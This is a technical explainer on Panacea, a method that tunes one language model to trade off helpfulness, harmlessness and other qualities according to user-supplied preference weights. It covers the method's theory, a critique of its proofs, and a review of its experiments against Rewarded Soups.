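# Panacea: one language model tuned to serve any weighting of preferences

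## Single scores, preference weights and Pareto optimality

Panacea is a method for fine-tuning a large language model so that one model can balance qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness in many different ways. A user or developer supplies a list of weights, for example 70% helpful and 30% harmless, and the model's responses shift to match without further training. The name is short for "Pareto alignment via preference adaptation". Zhong, Ma and six colleagues at Peking University, the research institute BIGAI and City University of Hong Kong introduced the method in *Panacea* in February 2024 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year.

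Panacea challenges a common practice in training chatbots, in which developers show people two answers and record only which one they judge better. Two people can agree that one answer is more useful and the other safer, yet choose differently because they weigh usefulness and safety differently.

### Training on a single verdict

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call these probabilities the model's policy. Training on large amounts of text makes the model fluent, and developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant.

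Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts x with good example responses y and train the model to raise the average of log π(y|x) over those examples. The tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, for later stages.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses comparisons. Labellers choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x,y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

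P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means that the labeller picks the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing. With the scores in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

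The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The exact solution, π*(y|x), is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which weights each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs that formula backwards. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so developers can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, DPO maximises

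log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

It needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, but it still learns from one verdict per pair.

### Weights in place of a verdict

In their conference slides, Zhong and colleagues compare the problem to choosing between two T-shirts, one fashionable and expensive, the other plain and cheap. Shoppers agree on these facts but disagree about which shirt is better. The slides propose asking about each quality separately. Each such quality is called a preference dimension, and each dimension i has its own data and, in RLHF, its own reward model r_i.

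A preference vector λ = (λ₁, …, λ_m) holds one non-negative weight per preference dimension, and the weights sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the preference simplex, which is a line segment for two dimensions and a triangle for three. Each vertex puts all the weight on a single dimension.

Let J_i be a policy's score on dimension i, which in RLHF means the expected reward r_i minus the KL penalty. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front. If the two dimensions are helpfulness and harmlessness, moving along the front to gain helpfulness always means losing some harmlessness.

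The simplest way to pick a point on the front is linear scalarization, which maximises the weighted sum Σλ_i J_i. Since the weights sum to 1, the KL penalty appears once, and the optimal policy has the same form as before:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(Σλ_i r_i(x,y)/β).

When every weight is positive, this policy is Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Zhong and colleagues also check that the formula gives the same policy even though comparisons determine each r_i only up to an added constant for each prompt. These constants cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

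This invented example applies the formula to a prompt from the Panacea paper, "What are different ways that a car can be stolen?" The numbers are not from the paper. Suppose the model has three possible responses: a refusal, a general caution about common weak points, and a fully detailed answer. Their helpfulness rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and their harmlessness rewards are 3, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1.

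| λ (helpful, harmless) | Refusal | General caution | Full detail | Expected helpfulness | Expected harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 2.64 | 0.62 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 2.64 |

The balanced policy is optimal because of the KL penalty. A model that always gave the general caution would earn 2 on both dimensions, but always giving one response out of three incurs a penalty of ln 3, about 1.10, which leaves 0.90 on each. The balanced policy's penalty is only 0.03, which leaves 1.70 on each.

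The direct way to serve many weightings is to use multi-objective RLHF to train a separate model for each preference vector λ, with the rewards summed according to those weights. Covering two dimensions in steps of 0.1 takes 11 models, and covering ten in steps of 0.25 takes 715. Panacea instead uses one model that takes λ as an input through a small adapter inside the network.

### The argument that pooled labels can fit nobody

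Zhong and colleagues back their case against single verdicts with a theorem. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that everyone judges each separate dimension the same way, and that a person's overall reward is a weighted sum of the dimension rewards. Labeller h has preference vector λ^h and labels a share p^h of the data. The authors then write the training objective as the average of the labellers' own objectives, with each labeller counted by p^h. Collecting terms gives a single weighted sum of rewards, whose weights are

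λ_i^opt = Σ_h p^h λ_i^h.

Training therefore targets the labellers' average preference vector. If half the labellers have weights (0.9, 0.1) and the other half have (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which none of them holds. In the car example, the helpfulness-minded group would want full detail 63% of the time, and the safety-minded group would want a refusal equally often. The trained model gives full detail 27% of the time, refuses 27% of the time, and most often gives the general caution.

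The theorem rightly includes the word "could" in its conclusion that the model "could misalign with every labeler", because the model would exactly suit a third group with weights (0.5, 0.5). The theorem is an objection to serving everyone the same compromise. A compromise that fits each person poorly is not necessarily a bad collective choice, since the averaged objective is by construction the one that maximises the labellers' average score.

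The premise of Bradley-Terry choice is a standard idealisation for one person, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers does not in general behave like any single one. Majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when every individual's preferences are consistent.

Agreement within each dimension is a stronger requirement than the T-shirt story suggests. For everyone to share one reward model r_i, people must agree on how much safer one answer is, as well as which one is safer. Zhong and colleagues support their account by citing low agreement between labellers in earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. Different weights would produce low agreement, but so would careless labelling or different readings of "harmless", which a later section discusses. *What Does Disagreement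 Mean?* (2026) examines when comparison data can reveal what a disagreement means.

The weighted sum can't represent some ordinary preferences. For example, no preference vector describes a labeller who rejects any answer above a certain level of danger, however useful, but cares about usefulness below that level. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 also limits how decisive a modelled labeller can be. Someone who cares about both qualities equally, but distinguishes answers twice as sharply as a labeller with weights of (0.5, 0.5), would need weights of (1, 1), which sum to 2.

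### What a reward model learns from pooled labels

Even if all three premises hold, the proof skips a step. It averages the labellers' true rewards, which no developer has. A developer fits a reward model to the labellers' choices, and this averages their choice probabilities instead. The two averages differ because σ flattens out at the extremes. A labeller who finds an answer appalling can reject it at most 100% of the time, which is hardly more often than one who only dislikes it a lot.

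In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which quality they had in mind. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to labels affected by hidden context ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a random labeller prefers it to another response drawn from the pool.

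In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove that the best-fitting scores rank responses in order of their average win rates, given unlimited data and a score for each response that can be set independently. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response must equal its average win rate in the data, since otherwise changing that response's score would improve the fit. The orders match because the predicted win rate rises with the score. A real reward model shares parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases where such a model ranks response A below response B even though every labeller prefers A.

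In the symmetric car example, skipping the step does little harm, because the answers stay in the right order and only the gap between them shrinks. Averaging the two groups' rewards puts the general caution 0.5 points above each alternative. It wins 59% of the pooled comparisons against each, which gives it a lead of 0.36 in a reward model trained on them.

When labellers are unevenly split, the learned scores can rank two responses in the opposite order from the average preference vector. In another invented example, two thirds of labellers hold (0.7, 0.3), one third hold (0, 1), and they compare only the refusal and the full detail. The average preference vector is about (0.47, 0.53), which puts the refusal ahead by 0.2 points. But the majority picks full detail 77% of the time and the minority picks it 5% of the time, so full detail wins 53% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher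 learned score. The model is therefore not trained towards λ^opt, even though all three of the paper's premises hold.

Better statistics cannot fix this, because the information is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice. Their work also covers DPO, which follows the same Borda order. The Borda order does match the order of average utilities when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response.

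The harm from pooling labels varies in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of labeller, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, on a public dataset of chatbot responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward, and DPO ranked 67.4% the same way. Training only on labels where all three types agreed, a method that is consistent according to their theory, raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. Pooling therefore accounted for only a few points of the error, at least for disagreements about length.

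*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a way to estimate the population's average preference vector from anonymous labels if the dataset also records how long each choice took. This estimate would supply the λ^opt of the Panacea theorem, though the model trained on it would still be a compromise between people's differing preferences.

The theorem's broad conclusion still holds. When two groups choose a response at different rates, the pooled rate lies strictly between theirs, so a model that reproduces it matches neither group. But the theorem's formula is wrong to claim that the result corresponds to the average of the groups' weights.

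Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer evidence for separating the dimensions. They trained reward models on Anthropic's comparison data, in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The model trained on the harmlessness labels did so for only 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both sets of labels gave 25.1%, though nobody had chosen that balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

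### The parallel result in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, published an impossibility result in the same month as Panacea, and Zhong and colleagues cite it as support for their own. It handles the doubtful step better, because it averages the groups' choice probabilities instead of their rewards. It also needs no preference dimensions: each group u simply has its own reward function. The distance between the pooled reward parameters and the group's own is at least

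ε(1 − η(u))/(4D),

where η(u) is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how far its choices stand apart from those of other groups, and D caps the size of the features that the reward model uses. Small and unusual groups fare worst, a pattern that Panacea's theorem leaves implicit in the shares p^h. The result has a weak point of its own. It supposes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled probabilities, which the proof by Shirali and colleagues rules out in general.

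Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labellers with different tastes and trained one reward model on both. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. With a ratio of ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

Their remedy sorts labellers into groups by which of several reward models best explains their choices, then trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. On one dataset, the resulting model's answers beat the untuned model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mixture, the corresponding win rates were 55% and 45%. The remedy gives a fairer compromise but still produces one policy for everybody, whereas Panacea lets someone choose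 the compromise after training by supplying λ.

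## How Panacea puts the weights into the model, and what its theorem proves

Panacea has to turn two or three numbers into changes across a network with billions of parameters so that someone can choose a compromise after training. The idea of a single adjustable model comes from Pareto set learning, in which developers train a function h that takes a preference vector λ and returns a complete solution. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard form, in which h(λ) should minimise the weighted sum of losses for every λ. Older methods of multi-objective optimization, by contrast, produce a finite list of solutions, each with its own trade-off.

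Navon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks*, built h as a hypernetwork, a neural network whose outputs are the parameters of another network. Training it took about as long as training a model for one trade-off, and it could handle preference vectors it had not been trained on. The same design would be impractical for a large language model because the hypernetwork would have to output billions of numbers. Panacea therefore adds a small correction to the model's parameters and lets λ control only a small part of that correction.

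### From LoRA to SVD-LoRA

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, which multiply the signals passing through each layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds a trained correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W₀ has n₁ rows and n₂ columns, and B has r columns, the correction needs (n₁ + n₂)r trained numbers instead of n₁n₂. The correction's rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the output, is at most r.

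Small ranks are often enough. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, where LoRA with 37.7 million trained parameters performed about as well as full fine-tuning and cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Even so, a rank-8 LoRA for Alpaca-7B, one of the models in the Panacea experiments, has nearly 20 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues expected that generating all of them from λ would make training difficult and unstable. They turned instead to the form of correction used in *AdaLoRA* (2023), which imitates a singular value decomposition (SVD):

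W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ.

Here Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on, so the correction is a sum of components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th columns of U and V. Each component measures how far an input points along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. *AdaLoRA* uses the σᵢ to help decide which components to prune from each matrix, while Panacea uses some of them to hold the preference weights.

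### Where the preference weights go

In each adapted matrix, Panacea learns the first k diagonal entries in the usual way and fills the last m with sλ₁, …, sλ_m, where s is a scale learned separately for each matrix. The matrix becomes

W = W₀ + (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ) + (sλ₁u_{k+1}v_{k+1}ᵀ + … + sλ_m u_{k+m}v_{k+m}ᵀ).

The first bracket is the same for every user and can contain changes that improve all the dimensions together. The second has one component for each preference dimension, scaled in proportion to that dimension's weight.

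For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with k = 8 and m = 2, U and V hold 40,960 numbers each. Adding eight learned diagonal entries and one scale gives 81,929 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 matrices that Panacea adapts, so a two-dimensional λ sets 448 diagonal entries across the network. In preliminary tests on Alpaca-7B, Zhong and colleagues found that SVD-LoRA with a total rank of only 4 performed comparably to full fine-tuning, which suggests that one component per preference dimension may be enough.

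The scale s corrects for the difference in size between the preference weights and the learned entries σᵢ. Those entries typically ranged from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, so an unscaled weight of 0.5 could overwhelm them. Their size also varied between matrices, so each matrix has its own s.

Because the weights sum to 1, the matrix for any λ is the weighted average of the matrices at the vertices. With weights of 70% helpful and 30% harmless, each matrix is 0.7 times its purely helpful version plus 0.3 times its purely harmless one. Rewarded Soups, an earlier method, also gets intermediate trade-offs by averaging parameters, but it trains only one model per dimension, while Panacea trains the intermediate models too. The model's responses don't necessarily change in the same proportions as the matrices, because the effects of many layers compound.

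The diagonal entries are true singular values only if the columns of U and of V are each orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles to each other). UᵀU and VᵀV then both equal the identity matrix. *AdaLoRA* adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as either product moves further from the identity.

Zhong and colleagues say they also regularize U and V for orthogonality, but no such term appears in the paper's training objectives or in their published code listing. The listing covers only the layer and the function that inserts λ, so the penalty could be elsewhere in the code.

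The formula works without orthonormal columns, but Li and colleagues point out that components in correlated directions become entangled, which makes each one's contribution harder to interpret. If the helpful and harmless components were identical, λ would have no effect, because the two weights always sum to 1. But exactly orthonormal columns would force every dimension's component to be equally strong at full weight, because the dimensions share one s per matrix.

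### Training and use

One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of data.
2. Draw a preference vector λ at random from the simplex, choosing the vertices more often than uniform sampling would.
3. Insert λ into every adapted matrix.
4. Compute the objective J_i for each dimension and combine the results according to λ.
5. Update U, V, the k learned diagonal entries and s by gradient descent, leaving W₀ and λ unchanged.

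The learned entries and s start at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The extra visits to the vertices push each preference component to learn its own objective.

Panacea can combine the objectives by linear scalarization, the weighted sum Σλ_i J_i, or by Tchebycheff scalarization, which maximises

min over i of λ_i(J_i − z_i),

where z_i is an ideal value that no policy can exceed on dimension i. Since J_i − z_i is never positive, this means reducing whichever weighted shortfall is largest. Under mild conditions the weighted shortfalls are equal at the optimum, so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the second dimension falls short by four times as much as the first. The same λ can therefore produce different policies under the two methods.

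For DPO and SFT the ideal value is 0, the logarithm of a probability of 1. For RLHF it is the highest possible reward, which is hard to determine, and Zhong and colleagues found the Tchebycheff method less suitable there. Their RLHF version also takes the worst shortfall for each response and then averages, whereas the theorem covers only the calculation that averages the rewards first. In the car example from the previous section, with an ideal reward of 3, equal weights and no KL penalty, a policy that alternates between refusal and full detail has an average reward of 1.5 on each dimension. Averaging first therefore gives a weighted shortfall of 0.75, while the worst weighted shortfall for each response is always 1.5.

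Zhong and colleagues tested the design with two ablations, experiments that change or remove part of a method. In the first, they replaced the learned scale with fixed values from 1 down to 10⁻⁵, and every fixed value gave a significantly worse front. The reason probably has more to do with training than with what the adapter can represent. Unless a penalty holds the columns of U and V at length 1, they can grow or shrink to make up for a fixed scale, but gradient descent may not find the right lengths. In the second, they adapted only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers, only the first ten layers or only the last ten. All of these performed similarly except the last ten layers, and they chose to adapt every layer to give the model more capacity.

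After training, a user supplies λ and the software writes it into the diagonal entries. The prompt does not include the weights. A developer who needs only one setting can merge the correction into W₀, which removes the adapter's extra computation. In the published code, the whole model uses one λ at a time, so serving users with different weights in the same batch would require a modified layer.

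### What the theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem concerns a model that maximises the combined objective averaged over all preference vectors. It concludes that such a model recovers the entire Pareto front, "for almost every preference", under either scalarization. It makes two assumptions:

- For every λ, the model with λ inserted can reach the maximum of the combined objective.
- The policies available to the model include every possible probability distribution over responses.

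Most of the theorem follows from the first assumption. It has to mean that one set of trained parameters reaches the maximum for every λ at once, since otherwise it would describe a collection of separate models. If such a set exists, the highest possible average is the average of the individual maxima. Any model that achieves this average must be optimal for almost every λ, because falling short on a meaningful share of preference vectors would lower the average. The remaining step is to prove that these optima cover the whole front.

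An invented example shows how the assumption can hold for one training method and fail for another. Suppose a model answers a prompt with either A or B, and its adapter acts only on the last layer, so the log-odds of A change linearly with λ₁. Under RLHF with linear scalarization, the optimal log-odds also change linearly, because the closed-form optimum adds the weighted rewards to the reference log-probabilities. One such adapter can therefore fit every λ, provided it can represent the rewards.

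Now suppose that developers use SFT, and that every example for dimension 1 is A and every example for dimension 2 is B. The optimal probability of A is then λ₁, and its log-odds are a curved function of λ₁. A straight line for the log-odds that is correct at λ₁ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gives A a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.9 at λ₁ = 0.9, and 0.9 instead of 1 at λ₁ = 1. Sampling the vertices more often would improve the fit there but worsen it elsewhere.

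A real Panacea model is more flexible because λ enters every layer. A few components may also provide much of the correction a model needs. Li and colleagues report that the corrections in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA had an effective rank close to 1, although the tasks involved commonsense reasoning rather than competing preferences. Experiments are needed to determine whether one adapter can come close to the optimum for every λ.

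The second assumption is false if taken literally. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model computes scores for 32,000 possible next tokens from a vector of 4,096 numbers, using a matrix that Panacea leaves frozen, so there are many distributions it cannot represent. But the theorem does not need this assumption if the maximum in the first assumption means the best value that any policy could achieve. The proof can then use the set of all policies, including those the model cannot represent.

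### Checking the proof

Tchebycheff scalarization can reach every point on the front. If a Pareto-optimal policy falls short of the ideal on every dimension, setting each weight proportional to the inverse of its shortfall, 1/(z_i − J_i), makes all its weighted shortfalls equal. A policy with a better Tchebycheff value would then have to beat it on every dimension, which is impossible. However, for some weights the optimum may be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy beats it on every dimension but one may beat it on some and tie on the rest.

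Linear scalarization can miss points where the front bends inward. Suppose there are only three policies, with scores of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, but the third always has a weighted sum of 0.4, while the better of the other two always has at least 0.5. The proof therefore needs to show that the attainable scores form a convex set, so that the front has no inward bends.

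Zhong and colleagues try to do this with a lemma adapted from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023). The lemma is that for any two policies and any α between 0 and 1, there is a policy whose scores are exactly the average of theirs, with weights α and 1 − α. In the proof, Zhong and colleagues construct a policy that follows the first policy with probability α and the second otherwise.

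The mixture's scores differ from those stated in the proof. Mixing averages the probabilities of responses, but all three training objectives involve logarithms of those probabilities, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. The counterexamples and repairs that follow are not from the paper.

In the SFT example, dimension 1 rewards only A and dimension 2 rewards only B. One policy gives A and B probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). Each scores log 0.9 = −0.105 on one dimension and log 0.1 = −2.303 on the other, so their average score is −1.204 on both dimensions. An even mixture of the two policies has probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and scores −0.693 on both. If A and B are the only responses, no policy scores exactly −1.204 on both, so the lemma itself is false in this case.

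The mixture does better than the lemma requires. The same is true for RLHF, where a mixture's expected reward is exactly the average of the policies' expected rewards and its KL penalty is at most the average of their penalties. In the car example, an even mixture of "always refuse" and "always give full detail" scores 1.09 on each dimension, while the two policies' own scores average 0.40.

This inequality is enough to prove the theorem, because it makes the set of score combinations that some policy can match or exceed convex. This set has the same Pareto front as before, so every policy on the front maximises a weighted sum of the scores for some λ.

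For DPO, the mixture can score below the average of the two policies' scores. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected responses equal probability, the DPO score is the logarithm of the preferred response's share of their combined probability. If one policy gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.09 and 0.81, the policies score log 0.9 and log 0.1, which again average −1.204. An even mixture scores −2.218, because the second policy gives these two responses 90 times as much probability and so largely determines the mixture's score.

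Averaging log-probabilities instead fixes this. The combined policy is then proportional to π_a(y|x)^α·π_b(y|x)^(1−α). The factor that makes its probabilities sum to 1 cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the gap between their log-probabilities is the weighted average of the two policies' gaps. Since log σ is concave, the combined policy's score is at least the weighted average of the two policies' scores. In the example it is −0.693. With this change, the theorem's conclusion about linear scalarization also holds for DPO.

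### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem is about an exact maximum, but gradient descent stops after a limited number of steps and may reach a worse solution. A small average shortfall can also hide a large one on a dimension with little weight. At λ = (0.9, 0.1), losing a full point on the second dimension lowers the weighted sum by only 0.1.

In an early version of the paper, Zhong and colleagues add that the error on unseen preference vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of vectors sampled in training. This bound limits the gap between performance on sampled and unsampled vectors, but it does not guarantee that performance on either is close to optimal.

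The theorem also applies to scores that include the KL penalty, whereas the RLHF plots in the paper show rewards alone. Even a perfect set of policies can have a reward front that bends inward, though the authors treat the smooth, convex shape of Panacea's plotted front as agreement with their theory. In the car example, the front bends inward if the general caution earns 1 on each dimension instead of 2. The balanced policy then has an expected reward of 1.38 on each dimension, below the 1.44 halfway between the two extreme policies.

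Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the true Pareto front for a language model, so they judge Panacea by comparing it with models trained separately for individual preference vectors.

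## How well Panacea works: its experiments and later comparisons

Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea mainly against Rewarded Soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023. Rewarded Soups trains one model per preference dimension, all from the same starting parameters, then averages the models' parameters in proportions set by λ. A new λ requires only a new average, but the averaged model isn't guaranteed to handle that trade-off well.

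The way Zhong and colleagues averaged models in the Panacea experiments may have made Rewarded Soups look worse at intermediate preference vectors. Each Rewarded Soups model had its own U, Σ and V, and they averaged each of these matrices across models before multiplying the averages together. Halfway between two models, this gives each model's own correction UΣVᵀ a weight of one eighth (½ × ½ × ½), and the rest of the weight goes to products that mix the two models' matrices. Averaging the finished corrections would give each a weight of one half. With four equally weighted models, the weights are 1/64 and 1/4. The damage depends on how far apart the models' matrices drifted during training.

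### Measuring a set of trade-offs

For each method, Zhong and colleagues went through an evenly spaced grid of preference vectors and recorded the model's score on every dimension. They then computed four metrics:

- **Hypervolume** is the volume of score space that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), solutions scoring (3, 1) and (1, 3) cover an area of 5. Adding a solution at (2.5, 2.5) raises this to 7.25.
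- **Inner product** is the average of Σλ_i ξ_i over the grid, where ξ_i is the score on dimension i when the model receives λ. It rewards a model for scoring well on the dimensions that λ emphasizes.
- **Sparsity** is the mean squared distance between neighbouring solutions, divided by the number of dimensions. Lower is better.
- **Spacing** is the standard deviation of the distances from each solution to its nearest neighbour. Lower is better here too.

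A model that ignored λ would put all its solutions at one point and get a perfect 0 for both sparsity and spacing, so these two metrics mean little without the others. Hypervolume has no natural unit, so it can only be compared within a single test. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the outputs of their own reward models by 5 to match an existing one, which by itself multiplies a two-dimensional hypervolume by 25.

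| Test | Model and training | Hypervolume, Rewarded Soups | Hypervolume, Panacea | Inner product, Rewarded Soups | Inner product, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, RLHF | 517 | 915 | 11.26 | 14.27 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, RLHF | 519 | 840 | 8.59 | 14.68 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 / 0.317 | 0.632 | 0.639 / 0.637 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 / 0.334 | 0.641 | 0.653 / 0.652 |
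| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 | 5.37 | 9.19 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama 2, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Chat, 3 dimensions | Llama 3, SFT | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Chat, 4 dimensions | Llama 3, SFT | 0.14 | 0.38 | −0.65 | −0.43 |
| Chat, 5 dimensions | Llama 3, SFT | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.66 | −0.42 |
| Chat, 10 dimensions | Llama 3, SFT | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.66 | −0.47 |

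In cells with two figures, the first is for linear scalarization and the second is for Tchebycheff scalarization. All other Panacea figures are for linear scalarization.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The first tests used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. They avoided the released chat models because safety training had made those hard to steer towards answering hazardous requests.

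With RLHF, Panacea's hypervolume was 77% higher than Rewarded Soups' on Llama 1 and 62% higher on Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is the best supported in the paper because Zhong and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds and Panacea won each time. They ran every other test once, citing the cost. On Llama 1, Panacea raised the typical reward on both dimensions above the starting model's for every preference vector they plotted, which suggests that the shared part of the adapter learned something useful for all preferences.

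Rewarded Soups' solutions were more evenly spread than Panacea's on Llama 2, with a sparsity of 890 against 5,333 and a spacing of 90 against 276. Its low hypervolume and inner product suggest that its solutions were close together because they covered a small range.

The DPO results are much closer. They are scored without generating text, by the share of labelled pairs for which the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than that of the rejected one. Panacea's hypervolume was about 6% higher than that of Rewarded Soups on Llama 2. On Llama 1 it was 1% higher with linear scalarization and slightly lower with Tchebycheff scalarization, and a single run can't establish a difference that small.

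Zhong and colleagues also used RLHF on Llama 1 to train 11 separate models, one for each preference vector in the grid. Researchers usually treat such models as an upper bound, yet Panacea's front was better and smoother. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one dimension helped Panacea with the other. But a fully optimized separate model should be very hard to beat on its own weighted objective, so the separate models may not have been fully optimized. The plot also leaves out the KL penalty, so Panacea could have gained reward by moving further from the reference policy.

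The paper's sample responses give a rough sense of how λ controls the model's answers. When asked how a car can be stolen, the model refused if all the weight was on harmlessness. With 75% on harmlessness, it already listed methods in general terms, and its answers became more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rose.

### From three dimensions to ten

Zhong and colleagues next added conciseness. For RLHF, they scored it with a formula that gives a response of up to 50 tokens the maximum of 4 and subtracts one point for each further 50 tokens. Panacea's hypervolume was 26% higher than that of Rewarded Soups, whose solutions mostly bunched in one corner of the plot. With DPO, Panacea's lead was about 4%, and Rewarded Soups again had better spacing, at 1.98 against Panacea's 2.45.

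The tests with up to ten dimensions used SFT, which is easier to train. The three-dimensional version covered humorous, philosophical and helpful responses. Later versions added sycophantic and concise responses, and the full set also included creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting ones. To make the data, Zhong and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a system prompt asking for, say, humorous responses, and collected its answers to a standard set of instructions. They then trained the same model on these answers and scored it by its loss on held-out answers.

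Panacea's lead looks dramatic in ten dimensions, where its hypervolume is 0.12 against 0.01. The authors describe this as an order-of-magnitude advantage and say that the gap widens with more dimensions. But hypervolume multiplies the gains from all the dimensions together. A method that is 1.3 times as far from the reference point on each dimension has 1.3 times the hypervolume in one dimension and about 14 times in ten. Taking the m-th root of the ratio gives a rough gain per dimension:

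| Dimensions | Ratio of hypervolumes | Gain per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.28 |

Rounding makes the last row uncertain, but any values that round to 0.12 and 0.01 give a gain between 1.22 and 1.38. The inner product follows the same pattern, with Panacea leading by 0.16 in three dimensions, 0.22 in four, 0.24 in five and 0.19 in ten. Panacea therefore keeps its advantage as dimensions are added, but the advantage stops growing after four or five.

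A larger problem is that the starting model could already produce every style on request, since it generated the training data. The paper doesn't compare Panacea with the obvious baseline of telling that model to be 70% humorous and 30% formal.

The styles also conflict less under this loss than they seem to. Suppose a model picks one of the ten styles at random for each prompt and then writes just as the prompted Llama would. It gives each response at least a tenth of the probability that a specialist in that style would, so its loss on the whole response is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, higher. Losses near 0.5 must be averages per token, and over a 100-token response the increase is only about 0.02 per token. In principle, one model trained on all the data together, with no preference weights, could therefore come close to the best loss on every dimension at once. But someone who wanted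 a balance would get a humorous answer one time and a formal one the next. Low loss is thus weak evidence that a model can blend qualities, although some of the paper's sample responses do blend them.

A last experiment multiplied the preference weights far beyond their normal range. Panacea still wrote relevant answers when the weights were multiplied by eight, while Rewarded Soups produced unreadable text when they were doubled. Zhong and colleagues treat the two changes as equivalent, because doubling three matrices multiplies their product by eight. But Panacea had the easier test, because the change enlarges only its preference components, while in Rewarded Soups it enlarges the whole correction.

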